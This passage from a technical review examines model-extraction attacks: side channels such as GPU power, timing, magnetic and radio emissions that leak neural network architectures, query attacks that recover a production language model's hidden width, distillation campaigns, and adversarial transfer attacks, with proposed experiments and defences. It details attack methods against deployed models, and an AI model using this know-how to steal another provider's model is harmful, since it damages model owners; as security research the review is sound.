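weights. The number of blocks is relatively easy to estimate, because twice as many blocks need about twice as much computation and repeat the same pattern twice as often. The widths are harder. A block with $d = 512$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 2{,}048$ has 3,145,728 weights, and so does a block with $d = 768$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 512$. In a convolutional network, layers of different sizes constrain each other, whereas identical blocks give the attacker the same equation $L$ times. The number of heads doesn't appear in the formula at all. Eight heads with 64 numbers each need matrices of the same total size as 16 heads with 32.

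### Power and temperature readings

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied a leak that attackers can exploit without physical access. A cloud provider can divide a GPU among several customers, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, and ordinary users can read them. An attacker who rents one part of the GPU could therefore observe how a victim's workload in another part affects the readings.

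The first transformer tested was a small translation model with one encoder block, which reads the sentence, and one decoder block, which writes the translation. Power consumption rose to 6 watts during encoding, then climbed in steps to 20 watts as the decoder produced one word after another. Each new word lengthened the decoder's input and so increased its work. A convolutional network drew a steady load of about 27.5 watts, with no visible pattern. Larger transformers used more power and heated the GPU faster.

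For the main tests, Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 traces per model, each covering 120 seconds of continuous activity at about seven readings per second. They trained a classifier on 80 traces from each model and tested it on the other 20.

| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, nine custom language models | 4 | 100% |
| Blocks, once the heads were known | 2 to 4 | 96.25% to 100% |
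| Family, eight public language models | 4 | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Heads within the T5 family | 4 | 100% |
| Blocks within the Meta family | 2 | 100% |
| Family, eight public vision transformers | 4 | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |
| Heads within a vision family | 2 or 3 | 100% |

With one additional process running on the same GPU, the classifier still identified the language model's family 89.25% of the time.

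These tests are easier than they sound. Four of the eight public language models belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. More importantly, the classifier's training data included other traces of every model in the test. It could recognise a T5 model by its overall size and give the matching number of heads without measuring them. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can pick the victim from a list of known models, as Shukla and colleagues did with response times for 27 networks, including two vision transformers. It doesn't show that power readings reveal the dimensions of an unfamiliar design. ModelSpy, which uses radio emissions, did estimate the settings of networks outside its training data.

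Chaudhuri and colleagues reply that the most popular public transformers share a small set of designs. That is fair, but an attacker who recognises an unmodified public model can download it. The leak is more useful if the victim is a private, fine-tuned version, which should produce a trace similar to the public model's.

### The translation substitute and the transfer attacks

Chaudhuri and colleagues then built a substitute for a public translation model from the MarianMT family. The side channel had revealed six encoder blocks, six decoder blocks and eight heads. The substitute scored 44.12 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality:

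$$\text{BLEU} = 100\; b\; (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the $n$-word sequences in the translation that also occur in a human reference translation, and $b$ lowers the score if the translation is too short. Shares of 72%, 51%, 37% and 28% give a score of about 44.

The side channel did not reveal the embedding width or the feed-forward width. Every substitute that Chaudhuri and colleagues report has an embedding width of 512, so they varied only the feed-forward width. They compared the results by BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning.

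| Embedding width | Feed-forward width | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 93.5 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 93.08 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 93.53 |

An attacker apparently does not need the correct feed-forward width. But if a fourfold change in one dimension makes almost no difference, the leaked dimensions may not have mattered much either. A substitute built without the leak would have settled the question, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report none. They also don't give the victim's BLEU score for comparison or state what they trained the substitute on. If they used ordinary pairs of translated sentences, they trained a good translation model but extracted only the victim's architecture.

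Chaudhuri and colleagues also made adversarial examples for two of Google's vision transformers, using substitutes based on the leaked architectures. The fast gradient sign method fooled the smaller victim 83.38% of the time and the larger one 98.63%. Projected gradient descent reached 94.87% and 98.63%. The average is about 94%, but they don't report how much they allowed each pixel to change. They also don't say whether the substitutes started from the same public weights as the victims, which could explain much of the success. Again, they don't compare the results with those from a substitute of a different architecture.

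### Width from answers, depth from timing

An attacker can learn one of the missing dimensions from a language model's answers alone, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed. In its last step, the model multiplies a list $h$ of $d$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h.$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $d$. Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model, has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026). The logits therefore cannot vary independently. Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of 2, and $W$ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The lists (2, 1), (1, 4) and (3, −1) produce the logits (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, −1, 2). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so every answer is a combination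 of the same two patterns. In a real model, the attacker finds the width by collecting more than $d$ answers and counting the independent patterns among them.

Commercial services did not return all the logits, but some gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise the logit of any token by an amount $B$. An attacker could use this to push a chosen token $i$ into the top five next to a reference token $R$. If the service then returns log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$, the original logits satisfy

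$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each query gives the attacker four more logits relative to $R$. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of its ada and babbage models, which were 1,024 and 2,048. The attacks cost $1 and $2, respectively. They also recovered the width of a version of GPT-3.5 for about $200. OpenAI confirmed all three widths.

The same answers also reveal $W$, the model's final layer, up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix $G$. The attacker can't remove this uncertainty completely, because $WG$ multiplied by $G^{-1}h$ gives the same logits as $W$ multiplied by $h$. Even an exact copy of the final layer would be a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues know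 of no obvious way to extend the attack to another layer.

OpenAI and Google have since restricted these features. Ellis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker sees only the log-probability of each token the model chooses. They use prompts made of improbable character sequences, which lead the model to choose from many different tokens. They repeat the prompts until many of the same tokens have appeared under many prompts, then count the independent patterns as before. Across 32 public models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average and exact for four.

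The attack then uses the time a model takes to begin answering a long prompt. For a prompt of $\ell$ tokens, Ellis and colleagues approximate this time as

$$T \approx \alpha + \beta\, L\, \ell^2\, d,$$

and fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to models they can run themselves. The response time reveals only the product $L\,d$, so the attacker needs the width from the answers to calculate the depth. If the true values are 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, but the attacker estimates a width of 2,048, the formula gives 64 blocks.

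This shows how answers and a side channel can complement each other, but it is less impressive as a practical attack. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimated depth and parameter count were wrong by about 53% on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width. Estimating the width typically required about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The attacker would still have only a rough description of the architecture and no trained substitute.

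### Distillation across architectures

An attacker who wants a language model's abilities can train another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the victim's answer, the substitute learns by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log s(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The attacker can compute this loss without knowing the victim's architecture, because it requires only the text, which any language model can split into its own tokens and learn from. A 500-token answer also provides 500 predictions to train on, whereas a hard label from an image classifier provides one.

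Distillation across different architectures is common in the industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which outsiders came close to GPT-3.5's performance with few resources.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company later named seven laboratories in a report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models.

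OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the company linked a campaign involving more than 15,000 users partly to people connected with Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Further claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, come from anonymous sources.

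The accusers compete with the accused, and their statements include no controlled experiments, so it is unclear how much the accused companies' models improved. But commercial developers rarely publish their architectures, and none of these accounts mentions a side channel. If the campaigns worked as described, they worked without a leaked architecture and mainly required access to useful answers. Anthropic claims that restricting access to Claude's reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

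A leak could still help if the victim is a fine-tuned public model, because the attacker could start from the public model's weights, as Chen and colleagues did with image classifiers. Energon does not test this for language models.

### Weights at the scale of billions

Adnan Siraj Rakin, first author of *DeepSteal*, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can predictably recover the weights of models with billions of them. His own attack took 17.3 days on a network with 11 million weights. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights would take about 30 years. Rakin suggests that attackers should instead look for coarser information, such as the signs of the weights or how many are zero, and use training to estimate the rest. He acknowledges that this usually requires part of the victim's training data, which an attacker may not have.

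Carlini and colleagues note that existing methods for calculating weights from queries do not suit language models. These methods depend on ReLU neurons and on tiny changes to the input, while language models use other activation functions and accept only whole tokens. *GPUBreach* reads the weights of seven-billion-parameter models directly from GPU memory, but through memory faults that break the GPU's access controls, not through a side channel.

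Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence against Rakin's view in *Kraken*. They attacked the tensor cores of a GPU, the circuits that perform most of the matrix multiplication in large models. A GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, so they predicted the combined effect of these operations on the GPU's emissions instead of the effect of a single one. This reduced the number of measurements from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer, and they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small convolutional network. However, they chose the inputs so that each measured sum depended on only one unknown weight.

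Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover individual weights of Llama 3.2 1B from measurements taken a metre away. They targeted one weight in each of three attention matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven other weights that contributed to the same sum. This left 5,106 possible values per weight. After two million measurements, the correct values for the three weights ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

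They point out that an attacker may not need all the weights. Many developers adapt public models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix $W$ has about 4.2 million weights. If $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048, the attacker has to recover only 32,768 new weights.

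This makes the task far smaller, but still infeasible. Without the seven neighbouring weights, the attacker would have to consider about 22 trillion combinations for each weight. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker can hold the neighbours' contribution constant while changing the input to the target weight. In a language model, each token has a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't change one number without changing the others.

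## How hybrid attacks compare with query-only attacks

Several studies of image classifiers have tested recovered architectures against others, though Chaudhuri and colleagues did not. In most of these studies, adversarial examples made on a recovered architecture fooled the victim far more often than examples made on other architectures. But some query-only experiments suggest that matching the victim's architecture makes little difference.

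### DeepSniffer's targeted attack

In their preprint, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSniffer, their attack based on GPU memory traffic, on a ResNet-18. They randomly chose ten ImageNet classes with 100 images each and tried to make the victim model assign the images to specific wrong classes, some close to the true class and others far from it.

They used an existing method that makes each adversarial example on four substitutes at once. The idea is that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. If $s_{j,t}(x)$ is the probability that substitute $j$ gives to the target class $t$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises, in simplified form,

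$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_{j,t}(x+\delta)\Big).$$

All four substitutes in the hybrid attack came from the same leak. DeepSniffer had recovered the victim's layers almost correctly, and Hu and colleagues randomly picked four of the possible sets of dimensions, none of which matched the victim's. For the baselines, they used groups of well-known architectures.

| The four substitutes | Targeted success |
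|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and a DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 18.1% |
| DenseNet-121, -161, -169 and -201 | 25.5% |
| ResNet-34, -50, -101 and -152 | 43% |
| Four versions of the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

Hu and colleagues summarise this as an increase from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%. The 14.6–25.5% range leaves out the ResNets, which an attacker could easily have guessed. ResNet-34 was the most common victim and ResNet-18 the most common substitute in the 47 query-only papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined.

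The recovered architectures still raised the success rate by 33 percentage points over the ResNet group. Some of this gain may be due to depth, because all four ResNets in the baseline are deeper than the victim. The experiment also had no group of true ResNet-18s, so it is unclear how much the wrong dimensions lowered the success rate.

A second test used a single pair of classes and many random groups of four baseline networks. The average group succeeded 17% of the time and the best 34%. Every group above 20% contained a ResNet. The recovered architectures did better than all of the groups, by about 40 percentage points if the reported "40%" means points.

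The training of the substitutes is the least clear part of the experiment. Hu and colleagues explain that an attacker normally trains substitutes on the victim's answers, but for their own test they don't report the number of queries, the training data or the substitutes' accuracy. They also don't state how much the attack could change each pixel. The test is still good evidence that the recovered architecture helped, but it can't show how many queries the leak saved.

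### Leaks from memory use, magnetic fields and radio signals

Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues found in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022) that knowing only the victim's family can also help. On small Nvidia computers, any user can read how much memory and processing power the whole system is using. Their classifier used these readings to identify which of eight families a network belonged to. It was right 99% of the time for networks from its training set and 87.2% of the time for other members of the same families. Accuracy fell to 16.9% when another program was also using 100 megabytes of memory.

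The victim in the adversarial test was a DenseNet-121 adapted to CIFAR-10, with about 83% accuracy. Patwari and colleagues altered 6,000 test images for each group of substitutes and divided the images equally among the group's members. Each image therefore had to fool only one substitute before they sent it to the victim, unlike in DeepSniffer's test.

| Substitutes | Fall in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points |
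|---|---|
| MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 20.0 |
| Three ResNets | 23.1 |
| Two MobileNets | 24.0 |
| MobileNet, VGG-16, EfficientNet | 25.6 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-201 | 31.1 |
| Two VGGs | 31.7 |
| DenseNet-121, -169 and -201 | 54.9 |

The paper describes this as a twofold improvement. The DenseNets were 2.4 times as effective as the ResNets and 1.7 times as effective as the VGGs, which were the most effective of the wrong families.

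One of the three DenseNets has exactly the victim's architecture, and Patwari and colleagues don't say whether it was a separately trained network or the victim. The results for the mixed groups suggest that it was separate. Replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 in the first group increased the fall by 10.2 points but changed only a third of the images, so on those images DenseNet-121 must have caused a fall about 31 points larger than ResNet-50 did. If ResNet-50 alone caused a fall of about 23 points, as the ResNets did as a group, then DenseNet-121 caused a fall of about 54 points. Examples made on the victim itself should have fooled it almost every time, causing a fall of around 83 points.

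Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered architectures from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. They got the whole sequence of layers right for 40 of 64 test networks. They then trained substitutes for six CIFAR-10 victim networks and made adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, changing each colour value by at most 0.031.

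They also tried six standard architectures against every victim, so readers can check how an attacker who always chose ResNet-18 would have done. ResNet-18 is a natural guess, since 22 of the 47 papers surveyed by Oliynyk and colleagues used it as a substitute.

| Victim | Recovered architecture (average over four GPU models) | Exact architecture | Always ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
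| ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| VGG-11 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| AlexNet | 61.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |

On average, the recovered architectures did about seven percentage points better than ResNet-18, mostly because of gains against the AlexNet and VGG-11 victims. The matching architecture isn't always the best choice. Against VGG-16, ResNet-18 did 12 points better than an exact match. But a bad guess can make the attack much weaker. As a substitute, AlexNet fooled the five other victims only 10% to 12% of the time.

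Maia and colleagues also attacked four less common networks that classified MNIST digits. Adversarial examples made with a substitute that had the recovered architecture fooled one of these, a convolutional network, 87.8% of the time, compared with 22% to 24% for substitutes that had the architectures of the other three. The leak seems to have been very useful here, but they did not try a large standard network as a substitute for these victims.

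Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with ModelSpy, which recovers architectures from a GPU's radio signals. They used the fast gradient sign method with a maximum change of 0.03 and 10,000 test images per dataset. The table gives the success rates for CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Recovered architecture | Exact architecture | Best of the four other architectures | Reported "ensemble" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
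| AlexNet | 44% | 47% | 17% | 17% |
| VGG | 49% | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| ResNet-34 | 64% | 68% | 60% | 42% |
| ResNet-101 | 56% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| Vision transformer | 59% | 59% | 20% | 24% |

Xiao and colleagues report that the recovered architectures beat the ensemble by 22.8 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 on CIFAR-100. But every ensemble figure equals the average of the five single substitutes, apart from rounding, so it seems to represent an attacker who picks one of the five at random, not one who uses them together. Compared with the best wrong architecture, the average gain was about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. That comparison understates the gain a little, because the attacker wouldn't know in advance which wrong architecture works best.

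For the two ResNets, the gain over the best wrong architecture was six points or less on both datasets, because another ResNet worked almost as well. AlexNet and the vision transformer had no close relative among the substitutes, and their gains were much larger. DeepSniffer's victim was also a ResNet, yet the recovered architectures clearly beat its relatives. That attack was targeted, which probably makes a close match more important, because fewer changes move an image into one particular class out of a thousand than move it out of its own class.

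### Varying the architecture without a leak

Researchers disagree about how much the architecture matters when the attacker has only queries. Zhao and colleagues write that the choice "fundamentally determines the potential for successful extraction". But Knockoff Nets worked about as well across architecture families as within them, and CloudLeak did better with large substitutes than with simple ones. Papernot and colleagues' transfer attack also succeeded without knowledge of the victim's architecture.

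The most systematic test is by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*. Their three victims, all trained on CIFAR-10, were a SimpleNet with about five million weights and two ResNet-34s with about 21 million each, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. The attacker saw only hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues tested every combination of three substitute architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 and four ways of choosing queries, for a total of $3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 4 = 180$ attacks on each victim.

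They conclude that the substitute's architecture should suit the complexity of the attacker's data, and that the complexity of the victim's architecture matters less. They also note that most of the 44 papers they reviewed tested attacks with mismatched architectures, and take this to suggest that knowing the victim's architecture is not crucial. That inference is slightly too strong, because an attack that works with mismatched architectures may still work better with matching ones.

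The experiments also do not fully isolate the effect of architecture. The SimpleNet substitutes started from random weights, while the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes started from ImageNet weights. If a ResNet copied the SimpleNet victim better than another SimpleNet did, its starting weights could be the reason. The main measures were accuracy and fidelity, so the conclusion about architecture may not apply to transfer attacks.

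Some experiments found that matching the victim's architecture improves fidelity. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared convolutional networks with two, three and four blocks of layers. Agreement with the victim was generally high when the architectures were identical and lower when the substitute was simpler or more complex. The suggested explanation is that simpler substitutes could not represent the victim's function, while more complex ones fitted the victim's answers too closely and did worse on new images. This result contradicts the usual advice to choose a large network, but all three networks were small by current standards and shared the same simple design.

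The evidence is clearer for transfer attacks. *PRADA* (2018), which mainly proposes a defence, varied the complexity of the victim and substitute independently. It kept the Jacobian-based queries and training method the same throughout, and repeated the attack ten times for each complexity. In 19 of the 20 mismatched combinations, untargeted adversarial examples transferred significantly less often than when the complexities matched. No side channel was involved, so the experiment isolates the effect of the architecture better than the hybrid studies do.

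### The same answers, but different gradients

These findings are compatible if a matching architecture matters more for transfer than for accuracy. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports this pattern for a ResNet-34 victim. Substitutes with other architectures had high accuracy and agreed with the victim on most images, but their adversarial examples transferred less well. The paper's explanation is that these substitutes learned different decision boundaries.

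Suppose, for example, that an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in natural images. The victim outputs "cat" if $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The substitute uses $2x_1 - 1$ instead. The two expressions are equal for every natural image, so the substitute's fidelity is 100%.

The attacker now wants the victim to classify the cat $(0.65,\ 0.65)$ as a dog and can change each pixel by up to 0.2. Both networks give this image a score of 0.3. The substitute doesn't use $x_2$, so the fast gradient sign method changes only $x_1$ and produces $(0.45,\ 0.65)$. The substitute's score falls to −0.1, which changes its output to "dog", but the victim's score falls only to 0.1, so its output is still "cat". If the substitute had used both pixels, the attack would have lowered both, and the victim's score would also have fallen to −0.1.

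Real images have many regularities of this kind. For instance, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so networks can give the same labels while relying on different pixels. The training data does not determine which pixels a network relies on, and the network's architecture probably influences this. If so, two networks with the same architecture are more likely to be vulnerable to the same changes to an image.

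Querying the victim with unnatural images can partly make up for a mismatch. If the attacker sent $(0.45,\ 0.65)$, the answer "cat" would show that $x_2$ matters. The attacker in *PRADA* also trained on altered images, but a mismatch still reduced transfer.

Matching the victim's architecture does not guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer, because the weights also affect which perturbations work. Even with an exact architecture match, adversarial examples fooled ModelSpy's ResNet-34 victim only 68% of the time on CIFAR-10. When Jagielski and colleagues calculated a victim's weights almost exactly from queries, every adversarial example transferred. They generated the examples with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a maximum perturbation of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. A query-only attack can therefore achieve perfect transfer, but only on networks simple enough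 for the attacker to recover the weights.

### The attacks side by side

The table gives one result from each of ten attacks. A dash means no comparable figure is available. Transfer rates are for untargeted attacks unless noted otherwise. DeepEM is missing because the reviews that describe it give no figures for its substitutes.

| Attack and victim | Accuracy, substitute / victim | Fidelity | Transfer success | Queries for training | Main computation | What the attacker needs |
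|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid** | | | | | | |
| DeepSniffer (Hu and colleagues), ResNet-18 | – | – | 75.9%, targeted | – | System trained on 8,500 networks; four substitutes | Access to memory traffic |
| Memory use (Patwari and colleagues), DenseNet-121 | – | – | Victim's accuracy falls from 83.1% to 28.2% | – | Trace classifier; three substitutes | Program on the device |
| Magnetic field (Maia and colleagues), ResNet-101 | 91.7% / 91.6% | – | 88.3% | None | System trained on 500 networks; one substitute | Physical access; victim's training set |
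| ModelSpy (Xiao and colleagues), ResNet-101 | Within one point | – | 56% | – | System trained on about 2,600 networks; one substitute | Receiver within a few metres |
| Timing search (Duddu and colleagues), nine layers | 86.1% / 88.0% | – | – | 50,000 | 50 candidates | Running times; similar data |
| DeepSteal (Rakin and colleagues), ResNet-18 | 89.2% / 93.2% | 90.6% | Victim's accuracy falls to 1.9% | None | One substitute, after 17 days of leaking | Program on the machine; 8% of the training set |
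| **Query-only** | | | | | | |
| Jacobian-based (Papernot and colleagues), MNIST | 81.2% / 95.0% | – | 84.2%, with large changes | 9,600 | One substitute, retrained each round | Hard labels; 150 images |
| Knockoff Nets (Orekondy and colleagues), birds | 68.0% / 76.5% | – | – | 60,000 | One substitute | Probabilities; public photographs |
| CloudLeak (Yu and colleagues), flowers | 88.1% / 90.7% | – | – | 2,550 | Last layers of one public network | Confidence scores; related photographs |
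| Diffusion images (Shi and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 81.5% / 93.9% | – | 70.8% | 5,000 for accuracy; 150,000 for transfer | 200,000 generated images; one substitute | Hard labels; class names |

The hybrid attacks have no obvious advantage in accuracy. Some of their substitutes are very accurate, but the magnetic attack trained its substitutes on the victim's own training data. An attacker who already has that data and its labels has little need to steal the model to get a good classifier.

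The transfer rates also depend more on the tests than on the side channels. The magnetic attack reached 88% on a ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10, and ModelSpy reached 56% on a victim with the same architecture and task. Substitutes with exactly the right architecture reached 93% in the first study and 58% in the second, so recovering the architecture perfectly would have added little in either case. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from how they made adversarial examples.

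DeepSteal is the only attack in the table with a fidelity figure. Fidelity is hard to compare across victims anyway, because *Attackers Can Do Better* found that substitutes copy a victim's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. If the victim has accuracy $a$, and the substitute agrees with a share $p$ of its correct answers and a share $q$ of its mistakes, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q.$$

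If a substitute matches a fraction $p = 0.95$ of the victim's correct answers and $q = 0.40$ of its wrong ones, fidelity is about 92% for a victim with 95% accuracy but only 81% for one with 75%. The second attack looks worse even though $p$ and $q are the same in both.

The two attacks also require very different computation. A hybrid attacker must first train a system to read the traces, often on thousands of recordings, but can then reuse that system against other victims on the same kind of hardware. A query-only attacker skips this step and usually trains one substitute.

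### What else could explain the gains

An attacker without a side channel can test several architectures, as Papernot and colleagues suggested. In ModelSpy's CIFAR-10 test, this attacker could have trained all five substitutes and sent the victim 100 adversarial examples from each. Choosing the best substitute for every victim would have given an average success rate of 56%, slightly above the 54% achieved with the recovered architectures. With 100 examples, the measured rate would typically be off by about five percentage points. The attacker might confuse ResNet-34 with ResNet-101, which would barely affect the success rate, but would rarely confuse AlexNet's 47% with VGG's 17%.

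These 500 queries could therefore have replaced the side channel, but only because all five victims had well-known architectures. An attacker would need the side channel more for a private design, which might have no close match among known architectures, but the hybrid studies mostly test well-known ones.

An attacker can also attack several substitutes at once, in the hope that one resembles the victim. *Army of Thieves* used an ensemble to choose its queries and reports better transfer than earlier methods, even for a substitute with a different architecture. An ensemble does not seem to be enough for targeted attacks, since DeepSniffer's random groups averaged only 17%. The comparison is missing for untargeted attacks, because Patwari and colleagues made each example on one network and Xiao and colleagues' ensemble appears to be an average.

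Pre-trained weights are harder to separate from the architecture because public weights fit only the architecture they were trained for. An attacker who chooses the victim's architecture therefore often gets the victim's starting weights as well. Patwari and colleagues built all their networks by transfer learning. If the DenseNet-121 substitute and the victim began with the same weights, that may be why they shared vulnerabilities. The other DenseNets can't have started with the victim's weights, yet the group with DenseNet-201 also did better than most of the other mixed groups.

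*Attackers Can Do Better* reports that substitutes trained from scratch copied a victim trained from scratch better than a victim that started from pre-trained weights, which is another reason to keep track of the starting weights. Of the 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues, only seven reported how the victim's training started, and 18 reported this for the substitute.

The training data can also make a hybrid attack look stronger than it is. Maia and colleagues trained every substitute on CIFAR-10, so their comparison between architectures is fair. But an attacker who had to query the victim with unrelated photographs would probably get lower success rates. The advantage of the right architecture might shrink if the substitute learned too little for its architecture to matter, or grow if the architecture made up for some of the missing data.

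Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if both attackers know the same things. They distinguish four kinds of data, three kinds of answers from the victim, and whether the substitute's architecture matches the victim's, which makes 24 combinations. No combination had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none. A leaked architecture changes only whether the architectures match, so the right baseline for a hybrid attack is a query-only attack with the same kinds of data and answers. A few similar-looking papers won't necessarily include one.

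They also point out that most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, which may be unrealistic. According to a survey they cite, many deployed models can't be queried from outside, and some allow fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, although unlimited access is also common. A leak might be especially valuable when queries are scarce, but none of the four adversarial tests with recovered architectures varied the number of queries.

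### Isolating the value of the leak

A controlled experiment would change only what the attacker knows about the architecture. Researchers would first collect one set of images and the victim's answers to them, and then train all the substitutes on this same set. Photographs or generated images would suit this better than Jacobian-based queries, which differ from one substitute to the next. The experiment would compare at least these substitutes:

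- one with the victim's exact architecture, to find the most that a leak could add;
- one with the architecture that the side channel actually recovered, including its mistakes;
- one from the victim's family but with a different depth;
- a standard network fixed in advance, such as ResNet-18;
- the best of several standard networks, with the queries used to choose it counted towards the budget;
- a network of another type with about as many weights as the victim, to separate a match from mere size.

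The substitute models should all start from random weights in one round and from weights pre-trained on the same data in a second. Each should get the same computing time and the same effort to tune its training settings. Researchers would then measure accuracy, fidelity, and targeted and untargeted transfer, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout.

The result should be a curve for different numbers of queries. Let $T_{\text{leak}}(n)$ be the transfer rate of the recovered architecture after $n$ queries and $T_{\text{guess}}(n)$ that of the best guess. The difference

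$$T_{\text{leak}}(n) - T_{\text{guess}}(n)$$

gives the value of the leak in percentage points. The curves also give its value in queries. Suppose the recovered architecture reaches 60% after 5,000 queries and the guess reaches 60% after 20,000. The leak then saves 15,000 queries, which would cost $15 to $30 at the prices that Orekondy and colleagues quote. Few attackers would set up a side channel to save that much, unless the provider limits queries or watches for suspicious ones. If the guess levels off at 50%, on the other hand, no number of queries can replace the leak.

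One victim per architecture would not be enough, because transfer rates vary with the random starting weights. If the standard deviation between runs is about five percentage points, then with 16 runs of each attack, the difference between the two average rates would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gain of five points would then be fairly easy to distinguish from chance, but the smallest gains in ModelSpy's test would not.

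The choice of victim networks matters at least as much. Some should have well-known architectures, so that the results can be compared with earlier work. Others should have unusual architectures, like the MNIST networks of Maia and colleagues, but be large enough for realistic tasks. An attacker can't find these architectures by trying public networks and has to use the side channel to recover a design they have never seen.

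## Defences against each half of the attack

The owner of a network can try to stop a hybrid attack while the attacker is measuring the side channel or querying the network. Most defences address only one of these steps, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Some researchers attacked their own defence, while others only calculated how much harder an attack should become. It also matters whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence, because a defence that fools only unsuspecting attackers loses its value once it is published.

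### Profilers and dummy computation

The simplest defence is to stop other users from reading the measurements. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack, originally named EZClone, that uses Nvidia's profiler, a tool for finding the slow parts of a program. The profiler lists the kernels that a program ran on the GPU and the total time each one took. Using these lists, a classifier identified all 36 image-classification architectures in the PyTorch library. It needed only three of the 473 measurements: the total times of a comparison kernel and a convolution kernel, and the average time of a normalisation kernel. The January 2026 version extends the attack to 90 architectures, including language models, and again reports 100% accuracy.

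Attacks that follow a trace over time can fail if the victim runs its kernels in a random order, but EZClone uses only totals, which stay the same in any order. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, did not protect the victim. The two best classifiers still identified every network pruned to half its capacity, because PyTorch does not skip the pruned weights. Changing the GPU between profiling and attack hindered the attack more, reducing the best classifier's accuracy to between 72% and 75%, although it still named the right family 97% of the time.

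Anwar and colleagues recommend that operators restrict the profiler to administrators. This adds no computing time, but ordinary users lose a useful tool. Making the profiler's readings less precise would also make it less useful to them.

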